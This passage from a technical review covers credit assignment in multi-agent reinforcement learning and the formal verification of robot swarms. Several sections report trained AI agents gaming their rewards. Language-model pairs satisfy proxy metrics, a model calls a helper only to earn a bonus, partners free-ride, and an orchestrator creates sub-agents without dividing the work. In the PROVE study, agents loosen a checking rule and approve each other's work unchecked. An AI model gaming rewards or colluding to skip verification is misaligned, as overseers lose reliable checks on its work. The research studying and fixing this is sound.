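To compute an agent's difference reward, the program saves the state of the simulation, including its random number generator. It then reruns the same step without that agent's firefighting and compares the damage. Both runs must use the same random numbers. When Moghaddasi used fresh random numbers for the fire's spread in the second run, the variance of the reward was 934 times larger and almost half of the rewards were negative, even though firefighting can never make the fire worse in this simulator.

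Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each type of reward and tested them on 30 new fires:

| Reward during training | Average burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% |
| Individual credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

All eight teams trained with difference rewards beat their counterparts trained with the other rewards. The advantage was larger when the rules changed so that ground crews had to carry water and could start a firebreak from burned ground. Under these rules, the result was 11.3% with the difference reward, 17.5% with the local reward and 21.2% with the team reward (lower is better).

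The local reward gave agents the wrong incentives in the way the site example suggests. It gave two crews full credit for treating the same cell, and it rewarded work near the fire that saved nothing. Agents still did better with it than with the team reward, so noise seems to have done more harm than imperfect alignment in this task.

Moghaddasi's difference reward isn't perfectly aligned either, because it counts only the burning that an action prevents in the same step. A crew gets no reward for a firebreak that stops the flames ten steps later. In the one fire Moghaddasi illustrates, crews trained with this reward mostly attacked the flames directly with water. A longer replay might reward firebreaks properly, but Moghaddasi hasn't tested one in training.

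The method also needs a simulator that can be rewound, or a formula for the score. Yang and Liu propose another approach for systems whose engineers already have a model of good operation, such as the best load for each server in a data centre. Each agent receives a correction based on whether its own action moves the system towards that state. The noise in this correction doesn't grow with the number of agents, and on average their method learned within ten episodes with up to 1,500 agents. Their method depends on the model being right about which direction is an improvement.

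### Teams of language models

Language-model agents are comparatively easy to rewind, because a program can restore the text written so far and continue from there. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) computes a difference reward by removing one agent and keeping the others fixed. This takes far fewer evaluations than exact Shapley values, which require a score for every subgroup.

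*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies teams in which several models answer a question and a router selects one answer. Rewarding only the model whose answer is selected teaches models to get selected. If two models are both right and the router picks the first with probability 0.8, the first model earns 0.8 on average, even though the team would do just as well without it.

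Ben-Gal and Tong studied a broad class of rewards, including the difference reward, formed by subtracting a term from the team reward. They proved that if the term does not depend on the agent's own output, subtracting it leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. The subtraction can help only by reducing noise, so its benefit should depend on how much noise there is. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, teams of nine models learned faster with a difference reward than with a team reward, but there was no clear difference for teams of three.

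Removing an agent can also distort the measurement. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several agents each examine a region of a medical image and another combines their findings into a report. Training with difference rewards gave slightly worse clinical scores than training with a team reward. When one region's findings were missing, the combining agent received an input unlike those it had learned from, so the reward also measured how well it handled the missing findings. Ben-Gal and Tong describe an alternative that removes nothing and instead compares the agent's output with what that agent would produce on average. This measures whether the particular output helped, not whether the team needs the agent.

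## Do trained teams pursue the goal that was meant?

Difference rewards need a formula for the team score or a simulator that a program can rewind. When neither is available, researchers often train a neural network to predict the team's score and use its predictions to guide each agent. During training, the network takes every agent's situation as input. Afterwards, each agent acts without the network, using only what it senses itself. Errors in the predictions can steer the team away from the best behavior available to it. Even if the predictions are accurate, the team learns to raise its score, and a higher score may not be what the designer wanted.

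### Two robots and a crate

Suppose two warehouse robots each choose between lifting a heavy crate, sweeping the floor and sorting parts. If both lift, the team scores 10. If exactly one lifts, it scores 0, because the crate doesn't move and the other job is done less well. If neither lifts, it scores 8.

One well-known method is COMA, which *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced. It compares what an agent did with what that agent usually does, while the other agents' actions stay fixed:

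advantage of agent i = Q(a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) Q(b, a₋ᵢ)

Q is the predicted team score, a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i chooses action b. The baseline in a difference reward is the team's score with the agent absent, while COMA's baseline is the average predicted score over the agent's possible actions, weighted by πᵢ(b).

If both robots start by choosing at random, lifting has an advantage of 10 − 10/3, or about 6.7, when the partner also lifts, and 0 − 16/3, or about −5.3, when the partner does something else. The partner lifts only a third of the time, so the average advantage of lifting is about −1.3, and both robots learn to stop lifting. They end up with 8 instead of 10, even though the prediction was perfect.

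COMA learned faster than comparable methods and performed better by the end of training in battles from the video game StarCraft. But according to the paper, it is likely to have difficulty with large teams, because the predicting network becomes harder to train and the agents' exploration becomes harder to coordinate.

### What QMIX can't represent

*Value decomposition* gives each agent its own table or network of action values and combines these values into a prediction of the team score. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) describes the two classic versions, VDN and QMIX. VDN adds the individual values. QMIX allows any combination that meets the *monotonicity* condition, which means that the predicted team score never falls when an individual value rises.

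The condition avoids a large search. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, but under QMIX each agent can pick its own highest-valued action, and the result is the joint action with the highest predicted score. The drawback, as *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, is that each agent's ranking of its actions stays the same whatever the others do.

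The crate breaks this rule. Lifting is a robot's best action if its partner lifts, and its worst otherwise. QMIX has to choose one ranking, and these are the closest predictions it can make if the robots try all nine combinations equally often:

| What the robots do | Combinations | True score | Prediction with lifting ranked last | Prediction with lifting ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
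| Exactly one lifts | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither lifts | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total squared error | | | 80 | 128 |

QMIX minimises the error, so it ranks lifting last and predicts 2 for the best joint action. Rankings that differ between the two robots also give an error above 80. More training wouldn't help. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another table on which even an idealised QMIX misses the best joint action.

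Weighted QMIX, an early successor, gives more weight to errors on promising joint actions. If the error on the 10 counted ten times as much as the others, the best fit would rank lifting first. A more recent proposal, *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), drops the condition. With suitable exploration, its method learned the true payoffs in two small games where QMIX failed. In StarCraft and a football simulator, though, the method also received extra rewards for exploring. In the same experiments, an older alternative called QTRAN did well on the small games and badly on the large ones, so good results on small games may not carry over.

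Monotonic mixing is still in use. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies it to teams of language models. This use seems reasonable when an agent's good contribution stays good whatever the other agents do, but risky when the goal needs several agents to change their behaviour together.

### From a formula to a reward

A goal in temporal logic often depends on history. For example, two robots standing beside a truck should be rewarded only if they brought the crate, and their positions alone don't show that. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that tracks this history by changing state when certain events happen, and it gives rewards as it does so.

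Take the formula ◇(gripped ∧ ◇delivered) ∧ (¬dropped U delivered), which means "the robots eventually grip the crate and later deliver it, and they don't drop it before then" (U is read "until"). It becomes this machine:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Both robots grip the crate | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | The crate reaches the truck | Done | 1 |
| Carrying | The crate falls | Failed | 0 |

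Each robot receives the machine's state along with its sensor readings, so it can learn to behave differently before and after the grip.

Neary and Wu (2020), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split a team's reward machine into one smaller machine per agent. Each agent then learns its sub-task from its own surroundings and simplified information about its teammates, such as "the other robot has gripped". In three simulated tasks, this method found a successful team behaviour about ten times faster than a single learner that controlled all the agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) extends the idea by arranging reward machines in a hierarchy.

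The split requires that robots can sense the relevant events or hear about them. No single robot can sense that the swarm has just broken in two, so a simulator would have to detect this during training. There is also no moment at which □ one-piece has succeeded, so the reward machine can only penalise a failure. Anything missing from the formula is also missing from the reward machine. If the formula omits the clause about dropping, the robots earn the full reward for a crate that arrives broken.

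### Training one agent to stand for thousands

If 1,000 agents can each be in one of ten states, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states, far too many to learn about. *Mean-field reinforcement learning* tracks only ten numbers, the fraction of agents in each state. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the basic idea as replacing the population with one representative agent whose environment includes those fractions.

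One way to train the agent is to guess the fractions, find its best behaviour given that guess, work out what the fractions would be if everybody behaved this way, and repeat until the guessed and resulting fractions match. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this produces an equilibrium, in which the agent responds as well as possible to the population it helps to create.

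But an equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the group. Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it. The second road is never slower, so everybody takes it and the trip lasts an hour. If half of them took each road, the average would be 45 minutes. A designer with a collective goal needs *mean-field control*, which evaluates a behaviour by what happens when the whole population adopts it. Written down, this problem looks almost the same as finding an equilibrium, so it's easy to train for the wrong one.

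When each agent has many possible states, even the list of fractions gets too long. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) trains a neural network to produce a short summary of the population, which improved reward prediction and the resulting behaviour for a network of the same size. Neither approach helps with connectedness, because the fractions don't record which agents are linked.

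### One reward for two language models

A language model's "action" is a whole text, so a team of models has too many possible joint actions to list. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the predicting and mixing networks of COMA and QMIX don't scale well to so many actions. The paper's method, MAGRPO, gives all the models the same reward. The team answers the same task several times, and training makes each model more likely to write what it wrote in the answers that scored above average.

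They avoid splitting the reward because a bad split can reward an agent for reducing the total. In their example, two agents get a total of 10 if they cooperate, or 7 if one deviates. If each gets 5 of the 10 but the deviator gets 6 of the 7, each agent prefers to be the one that deviates, and the pair ends up with 7.

In one experiment, two small models wrote a short and a long summary of the same Reddit post. After training, they scored 94.5% of the maximum, compared with 23.2% for untrained models working in parallel. The score measures the relative length and vocabulary of the two summaries, how many words they share, and how many kinds of transition word they use, but not whether they are true to the post. Liu and colleagues call these measures simple approximations. The experiment shows that the pair learned to satisfy them together, which is a much weaker result than learning to summarise.

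The coding experiment has a better test, because programs either pass their unit tests or don't. One model writes a helper function and the other writes the main function, without seeing each other's work. The experiment compares the pair with a single model about as large as the two together.

| Who writes the code | Tests passed, HumanEval | Tests passed, problems chosen for teamwork |
|---|---|---|
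| Single model | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| Single model, further trained | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Two models in parallel | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Two models trained with MAGRPO | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| The same, with a second attempt after error messages | 68.4% | 75.0% |

Joint training helped a lot, but on ordinary problems the pair beat a single model only when the pair also got error messages, which the single model didn't.

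The reward was layered, so the models had to define both functions, then write valid code, then pass tests before they could earn a bonus for cooperating. They earned part of that bonus if the main function called the helper, and more if it did real work of its own, since otherwise it might only return the helper's answer. The pair reached 83.4% of the cooperation score on HumanEval but passed fewer tests than the single model. The main model often wrote code that called the helper and then solved the whole problem again as a backup. This can rescue a program when the helper crashes, but it also earns the bonus without much division of labour.

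### The partner that stopped contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports free riding in a trained pair of agents. One agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and the other carries out the steps. They take turns, share network weights, and receive the same reward for a correct final answer.

As training went on, the second agent increasingly replied with blanks, or copied and summarised the planner. Zhang and colleagues measured its influence by hiding its messages from the model and checking how much the next message changed, and found that the influence fell towards zero. Across seven benchmarks, the trained pair averaged 51.97, compared with 55.08 for a single agent trained on its own.

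Neither agent could gain at the other's expense, so this wasn't selfishness. Part of the cause was that the training formula divided each conversation's contribution by its number of turns, to stop long conversations from dominating. Each turn got a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn conversation and 1/6 in a six-turn one. When both conversations led to a correct answer, training usually reinforced the shorter one more strongly, and conversations with a lazy partner tend to be short.

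Telling the agents not to give trivial replies helped only a little. Zhang and colleagues removed the division and added two rewards, one for messages that influence the next step and one for discarding earlier work when a fresh start makes the right answer more likely. The average rose to 58.43. On a set of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.34. The score fell to 45.31 without the influence reward, to 47.85 with the old division kept, and to 50.58 without the restart reward.

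An influence reward risks encouraging confusing messages, since they can have a lot of influence. Here the reward for a correct answer presumably limited that risk.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 also had to fix how training compares answers. After a few turns, two conversations about the same task may have little in common, so *Stronger-MAS* (2025) compares answers separately for each agent and turn. Accuracy on planning puzzles rose from 14–47% to 96.0–99.5%, with smaller gains in coding and mathematics. *Dr. MAS* (2026) found that training was unstable when agents with different roles were graded against one common average, and steadier when each agent had its own. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* brings back predicting networks to reduce the noise in methods such as MAGRPO.

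### Moonshot's parallel agents

Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot, can split a task among many copies of itself. An *orchestrator* creates these sub-agents, gives them work and combines their results. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and froze the sub-agents. A correct final answer doesn't show that every sub-agent did well, and freezing them avoids having to work out which ones did. It also reduces the multi-agent learning problem to a single-agent one.

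A reward for the final result alone wasn't enough. The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. So the company added a reward for creating sub-agents, which invites the opposite failure, *spurious parallelism*: the orchestrator creates lots of sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. A third term therefore rewards sub-tasks that get finished. The full reward is

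λ₁ × (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of sub-tasks finished) + (quality of the result)

and Moonshot gradually lowered λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end only the result counted. That matters, because an orchestrator could presumably collect both extra rewards by handing out trivial sub-tasks.

Moonshot also limited the number of *critical steps*, which includes only the steps taken by the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If three sub-agents take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the group counts as 40. Dividing the same work evenly would reduce that to 20, but adding ten idle sub-agents would not reduce it at all. On broad search tasks, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

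*SwarmBench* (2026) suggests that the gap between activity and benefit did not fully close. Of the models tested, Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. Moonshot has continued to use the training method for its later swarms, which, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page, use up to 300 sub-agents.

Sub-agents can also be trained instead of frozen. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), training the main agent and its sub-agents together gave better results than training only the main agent, and both approaches did better than a single agent.

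Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists similar ways teams exploit extra rewards. Rewarding tool calls leads to redundant calls, and scoring messages leads to longer messages. When the judge is a language model from the same family as the agents, the two can drift together until the judge's score means little. In every surveyed method that mixed several rewards, the designers set the weights by hand.

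### Agents that approve each other's work

Sometimes an agent scores worse for doing what the designer asked. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studied two language-model agents that each solve a task and then judge the other's answer, ten times in a row. The rule is to accept an answer only after receiving the partner's complete work log. The logs are too long to send, so the agents should always reject. But the feedback depends on whether the partner's answer was correct, which it is 87% of the time, so an agent that obeys the rule is told it was wrong in 87% of cases. The agents write notes to themselves about this, loosen the rule, and end up approving each other's work unchecked in 65.0% of episodes.

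The obvious remedy is a penalty for accepting wrong answers. Luo and colleagues calculate how large it must be. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting a wrong answer. If the partner is right with probability p, rejecting pays better only when

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

That is about 11 for p = 0.87 and 196 for p = 0.99, so it gets harder to keep agents checking as they become more competent.

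Instead, Luo and colleagues trained the model with a reward for following the rule. Without the log, rejecting earned 0 and accepting earned −1, whether or not the answer was right. With the log, a correct verdict earned 1. Unchecked mutual approval fell to 1.0% of episodes, with no detectable loss in the agents' own tasks, and the agents still accepted work when the log arrived. This works because a program can check whether the log arrived, but many collective goals have no such simple evidence.

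### Partners from another training run

A team can also score perfectly by learning a convention that agents from other teams don't share. On the risky path in Devlin and Kudenko's game, the two agents only have to pick the same action, so one trained pair may settle on the first action and another pair on the second. Each pair scores 10, but a new pair made of one agent from each scores −10. If both conventions are equally common, randomly mixed pairs average 0.

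Researchers call a test with such mixed pairs *cross-play*. It matters whenever agents have to work with newcomers, replacements or another company's agents, and an ordinary evaluation with the original partners can't reveal the problem.

In a related test, Luo and colleagues paired their trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent still refused to accept work without the log, so its behaviour didn't depend on having a trained partner. The untrained agent behaved as before, so it could still approve its partner's work without checking it.

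## Can every possible behaviour of a swarm of fixed size be checked?

A team can pass every test and still fail in a situation that nobody tried. *Model checking* closes this gap by searching every possible run of a model of the system. For a swarm, it works like this:

1. Describe one robot as a *finite-state machine*, which is a list of the local states it can be in and the steps that lead from one to another.
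2. Make a copy for each robot and combine the copies. A *joint state* gives the local state of every robot at one moment.
3. Start from every permitted initial joint state and follow every possible step until no new joint states turn up.
4. Look for a run that breaks the specification. If there is none, the specification holds for the model. If there is one, print it as a *counterexample*.

The program can refute "the robots never collide" by finding one reachable joint state with a collision. To refute "robot 1 has a neighbour again and again", it has to find an endless run in which robot 1 is alone from some point on. Since the number of joint states is finite, such a run must repeat a joint state after that point. The program can therefore look for a reachable loop in which robot 1 never has a neighbour.

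The number of joint states grows exponentially as robots are added, a problem called *state explosion*. A robot on a five-by-five grid with four possible headings has 25 × 4 = 100 local states. Three robots have a million joint states, and five have ten billion. A program that checked a million states per second would finish five robots in under three hours but need about three million years for ten. Model checkers such as NuSMV store large sets of states in a compressed form, which helps but doesn't stop the growth.

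### Three robots on a small grid

Dixon and colleagues used NuSMV to check the alpha algorithm. Their robots move one square at a time on a grid that wraps around, so a robot that leaves at the bottom reappears at the top. Each robot hears others in the eight squares around it, and α is 1. The model also records whether a robot is moving normally or trying to get back to the others. On a 5 × 5 grid, each robot has 200 local states, so three robots have 8 million joint states. The largest model they list has 2.8 billion states. It has three robots on an 8 × 8 grid and also records whose turn it is.

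The property was that each robot has a neighbour again and again. Whether it held depended on how the model timed the robots' moves:

| Timing of moves | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, as long as no robot stops getting turns | Fails | Fails |
| One move each per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| One move each per round, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| All robots move at once | Holds | Fails |

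Dixon and colleagues blame the two-robot failures on the timing, not the algorithm. In the first row, one robot can take hundreds of steps while another stands still. In the next two, a robot that has lost contact may have to wait its turn to react. Real robots check their radio links several times per step, so two robots that lose contact turn round at almost the same moment. Dixon and colleagues were surprised to conclude that moving all robots at once was the most realistic option.

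But three robots failed even then. Here is NuSMV's counterexample on the 5 × 5 grid, with positions given as (column, row):

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), heading north | (0, 1), heading north | (1, 0), heading south |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 4), out of range |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | (1, 0), now heading north |
| 4 | (0, 3) | (0, 4) | (1, 1) |
| 5 | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
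| 6 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 7 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 4) |
| 8 | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | (1, 0), the same as step 3 |

Robot 3 loses contact and correctly turns back. Robots 1 and 2 are still in contact with each other, so neither turns. Robot 3 then follows them at the same speed forever, two rows behind. No robot makes a random choice in this run, so the separation isn't due to chance.

Doubling the radio range didn't help, and neither did raising α to 2. With α = 2, all three robots could end up driving in the same direction forever, each trying to regain two neighbours.

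These runs are small versions of the broken bridge that the beta algorithm was designed to repair. Nembrini had already described the problem, so the model checker confirmed a known flaw. Dixon and colleagues also proved something that simulation couldn't have shown, that when all robots move at once, a counterexample that doesn't depend on the grid wrapping around also works on every larger grid. A successful check of a small swarm doesn't guarantee success for a larger one, since the property held for two robots and failed for three.

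### Merging states that differ only in position

Many joint states are the same arrangement of robots, shifted or rotated on the grid. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, merge such states by keeping one robot fixed at the origin, facing north, and describing the others relative to it. When the fixed robot should move north, the others move south instead.

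On an 8 × 8 grid, this merges up to 4 × 64 = 256 joint states into one. The new model needs an extra variable that halves the saving, but the number of states for three robots moving in a fixed order still dropped from 403 million to about 3 million. Checking three robots on a 6 × 6 grid took seven minutes instead of almost ten hours, and the largest checkable grid for three robots grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16.

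This *symmetry reduction* removes the position and heading of only one robot, however many there are, so it helps less with larger swarms. With four robots on a 6 × 6 grid, the full check didn't finish within five days. But by restricting the starting positions, Antuña and colleagues found a counterexample, which is enough to refute the property for four robots.

Antuña and colleagues also wrote their own model of the alpha algorithm, which gave a different result. For two robots moving in a fixed order on a 5 × 5 grid, the property holds in their model but fails in Dixon and colleagues' model. Antuña and colleagues believe their model is closer to what the algorithm was meant to do, but say somebody still has to find out whether either model is wrong. They left out simultaneous movement because it lets two neighbouring robots swap squares, which real robots can't do, though Dixon and colleagues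 also had a sensible objection to the timing Antuña and colleagues used.

Timing can matter just as much in real swarms. In *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms*, Limsila, Sharma and Garcia (2025) propose a way to reason about a swarm's correctness without relying on the timing of particular hardware. They tried it on a swarm with a known fault. Both in simulation and with real robots, the swarm reached a forbidden joint state before they corrected the design and behaved correctly afterwards.

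### Counting robots instead of tracking them

If a goal concerns only how many robots are doing what, the model doesn't have to track each robot. Twenty robots, each with five local states, have 5²⁰ joint states, or about 95 trillion. But there are only 10,626 ways to divide twenty identical robots among five states. *Exact counter abstraction* replaces the joint states with these counts.

A single head count can stand for a huge number of joint states. "Four robots in each of the five states" stands for 20!/(4!)⁵, or about 306 billion, while "all twenty are resting" stands for one. *The Power of Synchronisation* (2017) uses the number of joint states for each head count, a multinomial coefficient, to calculate the probability of each possible starting head count.

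The abstraction is exact if the robots are identical and each robot's next step depends only on its own state and the head counts. Suppose four robots are resting, and each independently starts searching with probability one half. The model then includes every outcome, from none searching to all four, with the right probabilities. For example, exactly two robots start searching with probability 6/16, and the model treats all six possible pairs as the same outcome.

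Gainer, Linker and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Scale Verification of Distributed Synchronisation*, proved that a model based on head counts correctly represents a network of identical clocks that adjust themselves when they receive one another's signals. Each clock can receive signals from every other clock unless a broadcast fails. They couldn't prove a one-to-one correspondence between the head-count model and the detailed model, because only the detailed model distinguishes individual clocks.

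A goal such as "robot 7 gets back to the nest" can't be stated in terms of head counts. Head counts also omit positions, so they don't show which robots are in radio range of each other. A designer can make position part of each robot's local state, but this gives up much of the reduction in the number of states. With 100 local states per robot, three robots have 171,700 possible head counts, compared with a million joint states, and twenty robots have more than 10²² head counts.

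A coarse map loses detail but can make it practical to check every behaviour in the model. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, modelled small aircraft that search for a person on the ground by flying between points 100 metres apart. When several returning aircraft reach a fork, the model includes every way they could divide between the two branches, each with its exact probability.

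Even this model needed other simplifications. It launches one aircraft every ten seconds, although the intervals vary in the original scenario. It also ignores collisions, which had affected 2.6% of the aircraft in earlier simulations. The study supplements the exhaustive check with *statistical model checking*, which estimates a probability from a sample of runs and so cannot guarantee that every run has been checked.

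### Hundreds of foraging robots

Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, checked swarms of 100 to 500 robots with PRISM, the model checker that Brambilla and colleagues also used. The robots look for food and take it to a nest. At each step, a robot is searching, grabbing food, depositing it, heading home without any, or resting. The swarm starts with 2 million units of energy. A robot uses 50 units per step when searching or grabbing, 4 when heading home and 2 when resting, and each item of food delivered adds 250.

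| Situation | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Steady food supply | Is the energy never below its starting level between 2,000 and 10,000 seconds? | 0.59 |
| Shrinking food supply | Does the energy always stay above 1.9 million? | 1 |
| Shrinking food supply | Does the energy rise above 3 million and end above it? | 0.31 |
| Resting times that depend on recent success, 100 to 200 robots | Are at least ten robots always searching after 2,000 seconds? | 0.99 |

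The head counts in this study are approximate, though. Konur and colleagues calculate the average number of robots that should change state and round it to a whole number. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food, exactly two always find it in the model, but that would happen only about 29% of the time in a real swarm with those chances.

The 0.59 probability covers all the swarm sizes and all chances of finding food from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Since rounding removes most of the luck from each run, 0.59 appears to be the share of these settings in which the swarm keeps its energy, not the probability that a particular swarm will do so. The check covers every setting but leaves out the unusual runs in which far more or far fewer robots find food than expected. In a swarm of hundreds, such runs may be too rare to matter for total energy, but they could matter most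 for a goal that must never fail.

### From the model to the robots

All these results concern models, and real robots may behave differently. This is less of a problem for counterexamples, because researchers can test them. Dixon and colleagues fed the settings from NuSMV's counterexamples into a separate simulation and saw the same kinds of failure there. The claim that no run ever fails cannot be tested this way. Dixon presents swarm verification as an aid to design, not a replacement for simulation or experiments with real robots.

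One reply is to compare the model with the robots' program. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated robots with rectangular bodies and laser sensors. They ran both in selected scenarios and adjusted how finely the model divided space and time until the two behaved alike. Further simulations confirmed the model checker's predictions, including rare safety problems that ordinary simulation can miss. But agreement in selected scenarios is only test evidence, and Trinh and colleagues say that ensuring code matches its model is, in general, an open problem.

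Another reply is to model continuous motion. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) argues that most formal models of swarms leave out the robots' physical dynamics, which may be crucial to how the swarm behaves. The paper uses *hybrid automata*, which combine separate modes, such as "waiting", with quantities that change continuously within each mode.

A hybrid automaton has infinitely many states, so instead of listing them, a program calculates regions that together contain every state the system can reach within a given time. If no region contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that time. If one does, the system may still be safe, because the regions can also contain states it never reaches.

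Schupp and colleagues tested this approach on robots that have to synchronise their flashing lights. Each robot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and restarts it, and every other robot multiplies its clock by a fixed number, such as 1.3. If the result is 1 or more, that robot restarts its clock too. With 1.3, a clock at 0.5 jumps to 0.65. A clock at 0.8 would reach 1.04, so it restarts with the first robot's clock, and the two stay synchronised from then on.

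The first versions of the program could handle at most seven robots and couldn't follow them for long enough to show that they synchronised. After several improvements, the program verified synchronisation for 280 robots in just under four minutes, but only when given the exact starting value of every clock. When each clock could start anywhere within a range of one hundredth of a cycle, the program verified two robots but failed to finish three within its one-minute limit. If a clock might be just above or just below the point at which it restarts, the program has to follow both possibilities, and the number of possibilities multiplies with every flash.

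The clocks are the only continuous quantities in this test, which does not model the robots' positions. Schupp and colleagues' example of a single driving robot already has five variables, so checking in this way that a moving swarm stays in radio contact would be much harder.

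## Can one proof cover swarms of every size?

A model checker covers one swarm size at a time, and Dixon and colleagues found that adding one robot can change the result. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), give the example of ten flying robots that stay in formation until an eleventh joins. Checking only the planned size isn't enough, because the size changes when robots break down or operators add new ones.

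*Parameterised verification* means proving that a system has a property however many agents it contains, with the number of agents as the parameter. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) points out that this is difficult partly because there are infinitely many networks to analyse.

### Why no algorithm works for every system

Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that parameterised verification is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Their proof connects it to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do for every program.

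For any program and any number n, we can build a system that runs the program for n steps and raises an alarm if it stops within that time. Each of these systems is finite, so a model checker can decide whether its alarm ever goes off. But the alarm stays silent for every n exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that could check this for all n at once would therefore solve the halting problem.

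According to *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games (Long Version)* (2025), the system in Apt and Kozen's proof is a single agent whose description depends on n. But in a swarm, each robot runs the same small program however many robots there are. Later proofs cover that case. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (2016), describe the usual construction, which imitates a *two-counter machine*. This simple computer can only add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, and test whether a counter is zero, but the halting problem is undecidable even for such machines. To imitate n steps, the proof uses n + 1 agents. One agent, the controller, tracks which instruction comes next. The other n store the counters. For example, each can be idle, count towards the first counter or count towards the second. The machine can add at most n in n steps, so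 n agents are enough to store the counters.

The hard part is the test for zero, because the controller has to establish that no agent is counting towards a counter. In a ring, it can send a message past every agent and check what comes back. If agents only meet in pairs, the controller can never be sure that no such agent remains, which is also why population protocols can't multiply.

### Ways of communicating that allow a general check

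So the answer depends heavily on how the agents communicate. For some kinds of system there is a *cutoff*, a size such that any property that holds for all swarms up to that size also holds for all larger ones. Bloem and colleagues survey the known results, which include these:

| How the agents interact | Can an algorithm check all sizes? |
|---|---|
| They pass a token round a ring, and it carries no information | Yes, with cutoffs of 2 to 5 agents, depending on the property |
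| They pass a token round a ring, and it carries a value | No |
| Any two can meet | Yes, for properties of single runs |
| Every message reaches everyone | Yes for "this state never occurs"; no for "this state occurs again and again" |
| An agent can check whether *some* other agent is in a given state | Yes; the cutoff is the number of local states plus 2 |
| An agent can check whether *all* other agents are in given states | Yes, under some restrictions; the cutoff is twice the number of local states plus 1 |
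| An agent can make both of these checks | No |

An agent that only checks whether somebody is in a given state can't tell one such agent from a hundred, so checking small swarms can be enough to cover swarms of any size. If each agent has five local states, it's enough to check swarms up to a cutoff of seven agents. But Dixon and colleagues' robots had 200 local states on the smallest grid, so the same formula would give a cutoff of 202. Their kind of model could handle only three or four robots, so that cutoff would be of no practical use.

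The problem is also harder when agents have distinct identities. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (2026) notes that even simple properties are then often undecidable, whereas German and Sistla found algorithms for identical agents that meet in pairs. The paper studies games in which one player has to reach a goal without knowing how many opponents there are. It turns each game into a two-player game in which a single adversary represents all the opponents.

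Undecidability rules out an algorithm that works for all systems, but a particular system may still have a proof. One way to find it is *induction*, in which the designer looks for a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false, however many agents there are. In the four-state majority protocol, one such statement is that the difference between the two sides' numbers of strong votes is the same as at the start. The property to be proved usually isn't strong enough to serve as this statement by itself, so *Formal Verification of Parameterized Systems based on Induction* (2025) describes finding suitable additional statements as the key to the task and presents a tool for it. The main applications of this work are protocols inside computers, such as those that keep several processors' copies of the same data consistent.

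### Checking population protocols

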